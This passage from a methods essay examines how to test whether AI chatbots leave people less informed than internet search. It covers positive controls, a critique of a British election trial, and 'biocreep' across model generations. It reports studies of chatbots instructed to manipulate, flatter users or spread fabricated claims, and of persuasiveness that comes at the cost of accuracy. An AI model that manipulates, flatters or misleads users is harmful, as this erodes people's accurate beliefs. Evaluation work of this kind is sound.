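People in the search group who use a chatbot also shrink the difference (contamination). If 20% of searchers paste their questions into a chatbot, they remove a fifth of it. AI summaries on the results page shrink it further. If 80% of people do the task and 20% of those searchers use a chatbot, a true deficit of 0.15 appears as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.096, just inside the margin. Either fault alone would leave it at 0.12, outside the margin.

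Errors may be rare, so a short session may not include one. If a chatbot misleads people in 5 or 6 of every 100 sessions, nearly everyone in a single-session trial will leave without a new false belief.

The questions can also be too easy to reveal a difference. In the BallotBot experiment, Ash and colleagues found a difference only on in-depth questions. In the extreme case, called a ceiling effect, people already know the answers and neither tool can raise their scores. False statements can have the opposite problem, since a claim may be so absurd that nobody will believe it whatever the chatbot writes.

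Unreliable questions have a less obvious effect. The reliability of a quiz is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to guessing and momentary lapses. Noise increases the standard deviation and therefore reduces *d*:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.4, which a quiz of only a few questions could easily have, a deficit of 0.15 standard deviations shrinks to 0.15 × 0.63 = 0.095. A bad chatbot can therefore pass because of noise when the margin is set in standard deviations. Researchers can guard against this by also setting the margin in quiz points, because noise then widens the interval without moving the expected difference inside the margin.

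Missing data can distort the comparison. If researchers fill in a missing final score with the person's first score, they treat that person as unchanged, which has the same effect as inattention. If the people whom a chatbot confused most drop out, the remaining scores will make the chatbot look better than it was.

### Repairing the analysis

The standard analysis of a randomised trial keeps participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they then did. This is cautious when the aim is to show superiority, but the FDA notes that it can lead to a false finding of non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency says that researchers should not simply ignore patients' switching to the other group's treatment. Participants assigned to search make a similar switch when they use a chatbot.

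Dropping the people who did not do the task can also bias the comparison, because those who remain may differ between groups. It is better to test attention and exclude inattentive people before assigning anyone to a group.

If researchers have logged who used which tool, they can divide the observed difference by the share who did the task, which gives −0.09 / 0.60 = −0.15. This assumes that the tool made no difference to the people who ignored it. The interval widens by the same factor, so to restore the original precision the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people (1 / 0.60²), or nearly 6,000 per group instead of 2,100. The FDA warns that adjusting for poor quality afterwards is usually impossible. For example, this correction can't account for sessions that nobody logged.

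### Detecting a benefit

A third group that looks nothing up provides direct evidence of assay sensitivity. If searchers finish knowing more than this group, enough of them must have done the task, and the quiz must be able to measure learning. The third group can be fairly small, because the whole effect of search should be larger than the margin. With 2,100 searchers and a search effect of 0.20, a group of about 300 gives a 90% chance of detecting that effect.

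The experiments by Taylor and Richey on crime rates and vaccine safety included a group with no outside help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than this group and were confident in what they had learned. Their results were not substantively different from those of Google users, although engaging directly with ChatGPT improved comprehension of what people had researched. Because both experiments detected learning from ChatGPT, inattention can't fully explain why ChatGPT and Google produced such similar results.

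But an experiment that can detect the whole effect of a tool may still fail to detect the loss of half of it, and a result of "not substantively different" does not establish non-inferiority. The third group makes the comparison with Google more informative, but the comparison does not show how much of search's benefit ChatGPT preserves.

The size of search's effect matters as well as its presence. The European agency expects the old drug to beat placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. If searching raised knowledge by 0.20 in earlier studies but by 0.12 in the new one, people may have been paying less attention.

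A third group also lets researchers calculate the share of search's benefit that the chatbot keeps, and inattention distorts this share less than it distorts the difference. Suppose people gain 0.20 from search and 0.05 from the chatbot, so the chatbot keeps a quarter of the benefit. If 40% of people in both research groups ignore the task, the gains shrink to 0.12 and 0.03. The shortfall drops from 0.15 to 0.09, which is inside a margin of 0.10, but the chatbot still keeps a quarter of the benefit. Contamination does distort the share. If everyone pays attention but 20% of the search group use the chatbot instead, that group's average gain drops to 0.17, and the chatbot appears to keep 29% of the benefit.

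### Detecting a harm

A trial that can detect learning may still miss a rise in false belief, because detecting that depends on asking different questions and on whether participants see anything misleading. People can also improve on one measure and get worse on the other. *The News with ChatGPT* describes an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. Those who used GPT-4o for news reported greater gains in knowledge but were worse at telling misinformation from accurate news.

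Drug trials have the same problem. If a side effect is equally common on a new drug and on placebo, the drug may not cause it, or the trial may have been unable to detect the difference. The FDA's 2001 guideline says that such a trial should ordinarily include a positive control, which is a group given a treatment known to cause the side effect.

Drug companies routinely use positive controls when they test whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram. A longer interval can lead to dangerous heart rhythms, and regulators start to worry when a drug adds about 5 milliseconds. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, the most common positive control is moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that usually lengthens the interval by 10 milliseconds or more. If a trial detects moxifloxacin's effect but finds none from the new drug,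 the new drug is probably safe in this respect.

According to the FDA, the effect of such a control must be clearly above zero. The control should also show that the trial could detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds, and detecting a very large effect is little evidence of this. If the control's effect is very large, researchers can check whether the trial also detected it at times when it was closer to 5 milliseconds. The effect should also be about as large as usual, because a smaller one suggests that the trial was not sensitive enough.

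The equivalent for beliefs is a chatbot that researchers have deliberately made misleading. Ideally, they know from earlier work that it raises false belief by roughly the equivalence margin.

### How strong a persuasive chatbot is

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) provides the best available estimates of how much a persuasive chatbot shifts attitudes. It reports the AI Security Institute's experiments on attitudes, mentioned in the first section. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for a set position. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

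A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 9. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a chatbot that is trying to persuade can move opinions in a short session. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

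An attitude trial that included such a chatbot and detected no shift would clearly have a problem. But detecting a 9-point shift doesn't show that the trial could detect a small one. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the shift would be 0.36 standard deviations, more than three times an equivalence margin of 0.10. A short written message would be a harder test of the trial's sensitivity, though still a fairly easy one.

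A chatbot can also change someone's opinion with true statements, so persuasion is different from misinformation. In these experiments, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, the experiments measured agreement with political opinions, so they do not show how many participants came to believe the inaccurate claims.

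In one condition, the researchers told a version of the Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to provide information, and it was no more persuasive. Telling a chatbot to mislead people is therefore an unreliable way to create a positive control. Researchers need to check the transcripts for false claims, and they will have more control over how much false information participants see if they write the claims themselves.

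### When manipulation has uneven effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments on public policy, investments and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with written arguments. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, and the other to argue for the same goal without deceiving anyone. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison condition was itself persuasive.

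On public policy, 30.3% of the manipulative version's responses contained at least one of the tactics, versus 8.8% of the other version's. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other. Experiments with this design can therefore detect the effect of arguing with a chatbot, but these results give no evidence that they could detect an additional effect of manipulation.

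On investments, both versions of the chatbot again did better than the cards, and the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards. On health, the manipulative version changed the minds of more people who had initially disagreed than the cards did, but it did not significantly strengthen existing views. The other version strengthened them less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the chatbot dull and repetitive on health, and that the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing.

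So a positive control that works for one topic may fail for another, and it can look weak because the comparison condition is strong. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Researchers should test the control on the topics and people in their own trial, and compare it both with search and with a group that receives no argument.

The effect may depend on people's politics too. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read AI summaries of historical events, some deliberately slanted. The conservative slant shifted the views of mainly conservatives. If a trial used that slant as a positive control, a detectable average effect would be weak evidence that the trial could detect harm among liberals. In the British trial, which the next section examines,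 Luettgau and colleagues also included chatbots instructed to be persuasive.

### The ethics of misleading participants

A positive control for false belief requires researchers to mislead people deliberately. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they invented the investment funds, food supplements and charities that participants read about. They did not let participants leave the browser window, so that nobody would find out these were invented. Every participant who reached the end saw a video and a written explanation, then had to take a quiz on them.

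Claims about invented subjects, such as a made-up charity, are much safer than false claims about real medicines or elections. But people know nothing about an invented subject beforehand, so they may be easier to mislead about it. A trial that detects false beliefs about invented subjects might still miss false beliefs about real ones. Researchers could compromise by using false claims about real but unimportant matters, such as the year in which a town built its library. They should avoid anything that people might act on before they learn the truth, such as a registration deadline or the dose of a drug.

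An explanation at the end does not necessarily undo the effect. Researchers can repeat the questions right after it and again a few weeks later to check whether the false beliefs have gone. They also have to reach people who quit early, who may have read the false claims but not the correction. Judging by the dropouts in the HPV trial, this could be a large group.

A stronger misleading control exposes fewer people to false claims. With 2,100 searchers, a trial needs about 300 users of a misleading chatbot that raises false belief by 0.20 to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. It needs 2,100 users if the chatbot raises false belief by 0.10, the size of the margin. Detecting the weaker chatbot's effect is better evidence that the trial is sensitive, but it requires exposing seven times as many people to false claims. Researchers who use the stronger chatbot should choose questions that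 are also likely to reveal a smaller effect.

Researchers may sometimes be able to avoid misleading anyone. When testing a drug's effect on the QT interval, the FDA does not require a separate positive control if researchers have tested the drug at a high enough exposure, commonly twice the highest expected in patients. Any harmful effect should be easier to see at that exposure. Researchers could likewise give people twice as many chatbot sessions as they would normally have. But this is a weaker solution for beliefs, because doubling the sessions won't help if the questions can't register a false belief.

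### When the positive control shows nothing

A trial could test for both kinds of sensitivity by including 2,100 searchers, 2,100 users of the ordinary chatbot, 300 people who look nothing up and 300 users of a misleading chatbot. If the ordinary chatbot meets its margins for knowledge and false belief, the conclusions researchers can draw depend on the results from the two smaller groups.

| Search raises knowledge compared with nothing? | Misleading chatbot raises false belief compared with search? | What the ordinary chatbot's result supports |
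|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Non-inferiority on both outcomes |
| Yes | No | Non-inferiority on knowledge only |
| No | Yes | Non-inferiority on false belief only |
| No | No | Neither conclusion |

When the misleading chatbot has no detectable effect, researchers should first look at the confidence interval for that effect. Suppose they expected an effect of 0.20. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, the group may have been too small to detect it. If the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06, they can rule out the expected effect and need to find out why it did not appear.

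If the control fails, the transcripts show whether the chatbot made the false claims at all. If it did, participants may not have read the claims, may have read them without believing them, or may have believed them but been asked about something else. Asking participants what the chatbot told them helps to separate these explanations. The failed control alone does not show that participants were hard to fool, because inattentive participants could produce the same result.

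A weaker effect than expected is also a reason for caution. Suppose the misleading chatbot raised false belief by 0.20 in a pilot study but by only 0.12 in the trial, or 60% of the expected amount. If the ordinary chatbot raised it by 0.07 in the trial, its effect at full strength could be 0.07 / 0.60, or about 0.12, which is beyond a margin of 0.10. Researchers can't be sure that both effects shrank by the same proportion, but they should report the calculation and treat non-inferiority as doubtful.

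Researchers need to specify in advance what effect the control must show, and report the result even if the control fails. Otherwise they could leave out a failed control and publish only the reassuring comparison. If the ordinary chatbot left people significantly more misinformed than search did, that finding stands even if the control failed, because the trial has detected a harm.

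## Checking a published trial of chatbots against internet search

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is a good one to check because it had a comparator, a margin set in advance and a separate test of chatbots instructed to influence people. Six of its nine authors work at the AI Security Institute, and one works at Anthropic, which makes one of the chatbots tested. The figures below come from the paper's second version, dated September 2025. The revised abstract in the third version, dated 21 November 2025, names the comparator as Google search and describes the conversations as "task-directed", but the sample sizes and conclusion are unchanged.

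### One survey and two experiments

The paper begins with a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs, which comes to 13% of eligible voters. The question covered any British current affairs over the previous four weeks, but the abstract describes the result as people seeking information relevant to their vote in the week before the election. When respondents were asked which sources they had used to follow politics over the same four weeks, only 9% named chatbots. The true figure for election use may therefore well be below 13%.

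In the main experiment, 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine. The topics were climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19, with eight true and eight false statements on each. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, researched two topics chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The topics they had not researched served as a comparison within each person:

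gain from research = (change in the true–false gap on researched topics) − (the same change on the other topics)

The true–false gap is agreement with true statements minus agreement with false ones. This within-person comparison is a strength of the design, as is the low dropout (5.9% in the chatbot group and 7.3% in the search group).

Another 1,711 people took part in the prompt study, all using GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to be persuasive with 355 people and sycophantic with 488, meaning that it should flatter users and defer to their views. The rest used it with ordinary instructions.

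### An older kind of search and an older kind of chatbot

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the search group used search without AI and that most of the chatbots could not search the web. The trial therefore compared two tools in forms that fewer and fewer people use. AI summaries may since have made search more like a chatbot, and chatbots that search the web now draw on some of the same pages as search engines. We can't tell from this trial whether the difference between chatbots and search has grown or shrunk.

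Voters also relied on sources other than search. In the survey, 54% had followed politics on television, 36% on social media and 29% through internet search. If a chatbot replaces television news for some people, a comparison with search doesn't show how their beliefs would change.

The participants differed from the electorate too. Fewer than 3% were over 65, compared with about 23% of the weighted survey sample, and only 6% had never used a chatbot. Experienced users may be better at getting accurate answers, or they may check the answers less.

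### The margin and the result

Luettgau and colleagues analysed the ratings with a statistical model whose units are log odds. Researching a topic widened the true–false gap by 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32), which means it raised the odds of a higher rating for a true statement, relative to a false one, by about 30%. The researchers treated differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The table compares chatbots with search on all four outcomes.

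| Outcome | Chatbot minus search | 95% interval | Inside ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (true–false gap) | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 | No |
| Trust | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | No |
| Political views | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.16 | No |
| "Extremism" (switching sides) | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.13 | No |

All four intervals extend beyond the region of practical equivalence on both sides, so all four results are undecided under the usual Bayesian rule. The paper counts it as support for equivalence that the interval for knowledge "fully encloses" the region, but the rule requires the region to enclose the interval. An interval from −5 to 5 would also enclose the region, even though we could learn almost nothing from an interval that wide.

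The trial could not have shown equivalence, because its interval is 0.22 wide and the equivalence region is only 0.10 wide. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have been inconclusive. The researchers did no formal power analysis and chose their sample size by looking at similar studies. Based on the width of their interval, a trial would need roughly 18,800 people across the two groups, about 16 times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of showing equivalence within ±0.05.

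The paper also reports that a model with terms for the difference between chatbots and search fitted no better than a model without them. This has the same weakness as a non-significant test, because in a small trial the simpler model can fit as well even if a small difference exists.

The paper gives no reason for its equivalence margin of ±0.05. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) set out the decision rule, and a common default that goes back to Kruschke's work is a tenth of a standard deviation, or about ±0.18 in this model's units. The interval from −0.09 to 0.13 would fit comfortably inside that margin. But 0.18 is almost as large as 0.19, the lower limit for the whole benefit of doing research, so a chatbot that taught people almost nothing could be judged equivalent to internet search. The stricter margin was the better choice, but the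 trial was too small to establish equivalence within it.

### How much of the benefit the chatbots kept

We can also use the interval to check whether chatbot users kept a reasonable share of what people learn from search. It excludes a shortfall greater than 0.09. If we take 0.19 as M1, chatbot users kept at least (0.19 − 0.09) / 0.19, or about 53%, of the benefit, which would just meet the conventional requirement of half.

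This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody planned it before seeing the data, and the percentage would change on a different scale. It also uses an effect averaged over chatbot users and searchers.

The last problem is partly fixable. Because of how the model codes the two groups, search's effect is the average effect minus half the difference, or about 0.25, and the chatbots' effect is about 0.27. If the errors in the two published estimates are independent, the interval for search runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.33. With 0.16 as M1, the share that the chatbots certainly kept falls to about 44%. With the synthesis method, it is about two-thirds. So chatbots seem to preserve a good part of search's benefit, but whether they pass a 50% requirement depends on the method.

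These intervals are probably too narrow. The model allows for differences in how highly people rate statements in general, but not for differences in how much research affects them. It also treats the 64 statements as the only ones of interest, although a different set might have given a different answer.

### Two puzzles in the numbers

The average ratings show a larger difference between chatbots and search than the model does. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. The gap between true and false statements therefore widened by 0.31 points for chatbot users and 0.18 for searchers, a difference of 0.13 in favour of chatbots. The model's estimate is 0.02. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, but part of the discrepancy may arise because the model subtracts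 the change on topics that people did not research, and its units are not points on the rating scale.

The prior may also have contributed. As printed, the prior for each effect is the product of two terms, each typically about 0.1 in size, so its standard deviation is only 0.01. More than 99% of such a prior lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the rule for equivalence would be met before any data were collected. The published interval is several times too wide to have come from that prior, so the analysis probably used a looser one. Seeing the result under a flatter prior would still be useful.

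The answer key also contains errors. It marks "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but the figure is roughly right only for electricity. It marks as true the claim that England and Wales have the highest imprisonment rate in Europe, although several eastern European countries have higher rates. It marks as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some researchers did publish that claim. A participant who looked these up and found the right answer would lose marks. A few such items among 64 can't overturn the main finding, but they make it harder to distinguish a tool that informs people well from one that doesn't.

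The measure of extremism is harder to defend. It counts people whose political views crossed 3.5, which the paper calls the centre of the scale, though the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. Someone who moved from mild disagreement to neutrality would count as having switched sides. Even with the right midpoint, the measure would still count people who switched from one moderate view to another, which is not extremism.

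### Why the persuasive chatbots made no difference

The trial detected learning, but it may still have been unable to detect harm. It would have shown that it could if the persuasive and sycophantic chatbots had made people clearly less well informed, but they did not. Compared with ordinary GPT-4o, they changed the gain from research by 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that even chatbots instructed to be persuasive or sycophantic did not change people's views more than ordinary ones.

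There is a simpler explanation for the persuasive version. For each topic, the researchers chose at random which side it should argue for, and the knowledge score can't register persuasion of that kind. Suppose the chatbot argues for stricter immigration rules. It raises agreement with every statement that favours this side by 0.3 points, and lowers agreement with every statement that favours the other side by 0.3. If each side has four true and four false statements, the average rating of the true statements changes by

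(4 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.3) / 8 = 0

The same holds for the false statements, so the knowledge score does not change, even though the participant now believes more of the falsehoods that suit one side. If the statements are not perfectly balanced, the random choice of sides cancels the effect on the knowledge score across participants. It also cancels the effect on average political views, because about half the participants are pushed in each direction.

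The researchers could use their existing data to check whether the persuasion worked. The instructions listed five opinions for the chatbot to promote, and these appear to be the same opinions that participants rated before and after. The researchers could therefore test whether each participant moved towards their own assigned side.

Cancellation probably does not fully explain the result. The persuasive chatbot also had instructions to use only true information, so there was little reason to expect it to spread falsehoods. Participants were using it to look up facts, which gives a chatbot less room to argue than a debate does.

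The result for sycophancy is a little more informative, since a chatbot that agrees with everything should teach people less. But the researchers gave the chatbot each user's political opinions, not their factual beliefs. It may have flattered someone's views on prisons and still given the correct reoffending figures. Reading the transcripts would settle whether this happened. The published estimate also combines the two sets of instructions, so opposite effects could offset each other.

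Other experiments suggest that similar models can change beliefs when their arguments all push in one direction and researchers measure the belief being argued about. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Americans who held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. Their agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 84% of a standard deviation. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time. Even so, the contrast with the British result is large, and one obvious difference between the studies is the direction of the arguments.

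The prompt study is therefore weak evidence that manipulative chatbots are harmless, and it can't serve as a positive control for the main trial.

### What the study supports

The best-supported finding is that people who researched these topics with a chatbot became better informed about them. The chatbots' effect, about 0.27, is well above zero and comes from a comparison within the trial. Agreement with false statements fell on average. These results are evidence against the expectation that ordinary chatbot use leaves people more misinformed on established political topics.

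The data don't support the claim that chatbot users learned "to the same extent" as searchers. The estimates are close, and a large disadvantage for chatbots is unlikely, but the trial did not establish equivalence by its own margin. A fair summary would be that the trial found no clear difference, and that chatbot users probably gained at least half as much as searchers did.

Reporting only that chatbots matched search would leave out a shift in political views that occurred with both. Research with either tool moved people towards progressive positions by 0.23 (interval 0.13 to 0.33), nearly as much as it improved their knowledge. That shift may reflect the facts, the sources or the participants, of whom 37% had voted to remain in the European Union and 20% to leave.

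Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered one country, one election, four issues, short sessions and a few models, none of them known for a strong political slant. The AI Security Institute adds that the results could differ with each new model release, but suggests that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". This is a reasonable reading of the average effect on general political knowledge, but the trial did not test whether people got voting rules wrong or changed their vote.

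The results also do not carry over to other subjects. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) reported in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions.

### A stronger repeat

A repeat of the trial in 2026 would need a chatbot that searches the web, as well as more than one version of search. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test examined answers, not what readers came to believe, but it suggests that how a chatbot compares with search could depend heavily on whether the search group sees AI summaries.

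Taylor and Richey have shown that a trial can include a group with no outside help. Adding a group that uses a misleading chatbot would bring the total to five.

| Group | People | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | 3,000 | The tool people now use |
| Search as it is today | 3,000 | The choice people now face |
| Search without AI | 3,000 | A link to the 2025 trial |
| No research | 500 | The effect of each tool compared with nothing |
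| Misleading chatbot | 500 | Evidence that the trial could detect harm |

The group sizes assume that ratings vary as much as they did in 2025. If search's effect is at least 0.16 and the chatbot must keep half of it, the margin is 0.08. With about 3,000 people per group, the trial would then have a 90% chance of showing non-inferiority if the tools are equally good. With 500 users of the misleading chatbot, it could detect a loss of about 0.15. A government body could afford the total of 10,000 people, since Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 trial, recruited nearly 77,000. But false belief needs its own margin, and a strict one could require far more people.

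For the misleading chatbot, researchers could adapt a method from *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026). That study's chatbot, built on GPT-5.1, could search only news sites of one political leaning in real time, and its instructions matched that leaning. In the repeat, the chatbot could instead draw on pages written by the researchers that contain fixed false claims about trivial matters. Every participant in that group would see the same false claims, pushing in the same direction, and the questionnaire would cover those claims. This would keep effects from cancelling out as they did in the 2025 prompt study.

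A repeat of the British trial should also change the questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the American midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. None of the trial's 64 statements concerned how, when or where to vote, and the trial did not measure which party people intended to support. A repeat could cover both voting procedures and party support. It could also borrow the measures of argument range and critical reasoning from *Search or Chat?* and its attention checks, placed before random assignment.

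The researchers could write several hundred statements, instead of using 64 fixed ones, and show each participant a random selection. Independent fact-checkers would need to agree on every answer before anyone sees how the chatbots respond. The researchers should score true and false statements separately. They should also have participants answer again after a few weeks, because the 2025 trial measured beliefs only right after participants did their research.

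## When each new system is compared with the last

If a repeat of the British trial found a chatbot non-inferior to search, it would be natural to use that chatbot as the comparator for the next chatbot, because users will switch from the old one to the new one. But each test allows a small loss, and the losses can add up even if every chatbot passes. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, warned that a series of such trials could end with the approval of drugs "no more effective than a placebo", as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies* (2010).

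### How small losses add up

Suppose search raises knowledge by 0.30 standard deviations compared with looking nothing up. Researchers compare the first chatbot with search and each later chatbot with the one before it, using a margin of 0.10. The table shows what happens if each system is 0.05 worse than the last, and what happens if each keeps 80% of the last one's benefit.

| System | Gain in knowledge if each loses 0.05 | Gain in knowledge if each keeps 80% |
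|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Chatbot 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chatbot 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chatbot 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every chatbot in the table is within 0.10 of its predecessor, but five losses of 0.05 add up to 0.25. Similarly, keeping 80% of the benefit at each of five steps leaves only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of it. If the losses of 0.05 continue, people will learn nothing from the sixth chatbot, and those who use the seventh will know less than if they had looked nothing up. The margin of 0.10 also becomes too wide, because it is a third of search's benefit but all of chatbot 4's.

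Biocreep can happen even when every trial's conclusion is correct. A chatbot that is 0.05 worse than its comparator is within the margin, so it is more likely to pass in a larger trial. With 2,100 people per group, it has a 37% chance of passing, and the chance that five such chatbots in a row pass is below 1%. With 8,400 per group, each has a 90% chance, and the chance that all five pass rises to 59%.

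A carelessly run non-inferiority trial is more likely to pass a new system that is worse than the old one by more than the margin. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Participants assigned to use a search engine have the same effect if they paste their questions into a chatbot.

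Each new comparison in the series also makes the estimated difference from the original comparator less precise. The estimate for chatbot 5 against search is the sum of five estimated differences, each with its own error. If each trial has 2,100 people per group, each difference has a standard error of 0.031 and the sum has a standard error of 0.031 × √5 = 0.069. Even if all five trials found a difference of zero, the 95% interval for chatbot 5 against search would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. One direct trial of the same size that also found zero would give an interval from −0.06 to 0.06.

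### Simulations of repeated trials

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 drug trials to see when biocreep occurs. The first trial compared an effective drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the next ten trials compared a new drug with an approved one, usually the one with the highest estimated effect. To be approved, the new drug had to keep at least half of the approved drug's effect, as judged by the synthesis method.

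Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions. They counted a drug as ineffective if the rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if the rate on placebo was lower than the rate on the drug. The table gives the worst result under each condition. Under many other assumptions, no ineffective drug was approved in any series.

| Condition | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
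|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| The share of patients who benefit varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
| The share who benefit falls steadily from 95% to 45% | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| The share falls, and researchers ignore the uncertainty in the comparator's effect | up to 48% | up to 36% |

Biocreep was therefore rare as long as the constancy assumption held, and larger trials made it rarer. But when the share of patients who benefit fell, an ineffective drug still passed in up to 10.2% of series, even with the largest trials.

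The comparator's quality usually rose and fell instead of declining steadily, because some new drugs were better than the old ones. But in one case where Everson-Stewart and Emerson made each new drug slightly worse, on average, than the current comparator, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of series and a harmful one in 13%. Neither happened in any series when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed.

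Series that later approved an ineffective drug also tended to start with a trial that, by chance, overestimated the effect by more than in other series. In one set of simulations, the first trial's estimate of the ratio averaged about 1.9 in those series and 1.7 in the others, although the true value was no higher than 1.5. For chatbots, the corresponding estimate is of the effect of search compared with nothing. If an early trial overestimated that effect, the later margins would be too wide.

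*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is more pessimistic, finding that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs may be great even when the comparator's effect is constant. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a failure. The 2015 study considers settings such as pneumonia, where an antibiotic meaningfully less effective than the best one does harm even if it beats a placebo. In the example, chatbot 3 teaches people half as much as search, which an election office would probably consider a failure even though the chatbot is far from useless. The study recommends using the best available treatment as the comparator and basing the margin on its estimated effect, with allowance for uncertainty and bias.

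### What has happened with real treatments

On average, new treatments in non-inferiority trials have not been worse than old ones. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) pooled 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The combined risk ratio was 0.994, with an interval from 0.978 to 1.010; ratios above 1 favour the old treatment. Where the new treatment met the criteria for non-inferiority, 58% of the estimates favoured it.

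Journals may be less likely to publish trials in which the new treatment did badly. To reduce this problem, Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, started from a public register of trials and looked for their results. Of the 66 trials with an estimate, 39 (59%) favoured the new treatment. The GAO's investigation, *New Drug Approval* (2010), was also reassuring. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design*, the GAO concluded that the FDA had kept the risk of biocreep low and that the drugs it approved outperformed a placebo.

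However, the margins in these trials would have given little protection if the new treatments had been worse. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 trials. For continuous outcomes, such as scores on a scale, the median margin was 0.42 standard deviations, about four times the 0.10 in most examples here. They then simulated a field in which 69% of new treatments are worse than the old one. Among treatments that passed trials with these margins, an average of 52% were worse. Tsui, Rehal and colleagues (2019), in *Most noninferiority trials were not designed to preserve active comparator treatment effects*, reached a similar conclusion about 162 trials by checking whether each required a new treatment to keep at least half of the comparator's earlier effect.

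So the good average record seems to be due more to the quality of the new treatments than to the strictness of the trials. An average across all of medicine could also hide a decline in one field. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises a concern about coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, because manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous one. Trials of stents and heart valves often tolerated a relative increase in risk of more than 50%. Chatbots resemble stents in that companies frequently replace them with similar products.

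AI models have generally become more capable with each generation, so their users' average knowledge may well rise. But a company could give up some accuracy in each release to make its chatbot faster, cheaper or more agreeable. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. If a company repeatedly gave up accuracy in this way, its chatbots would resemble the drugs in the simulation where each new drug got worse along with the comparator.

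Comparing two chatbots is also uninformative if nobody has established what either does to beliefs. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* makes the same point about comparing two new therapies that both lack good evidence, and recommends testing for superiority instead.

### Baselines in AI safety policies

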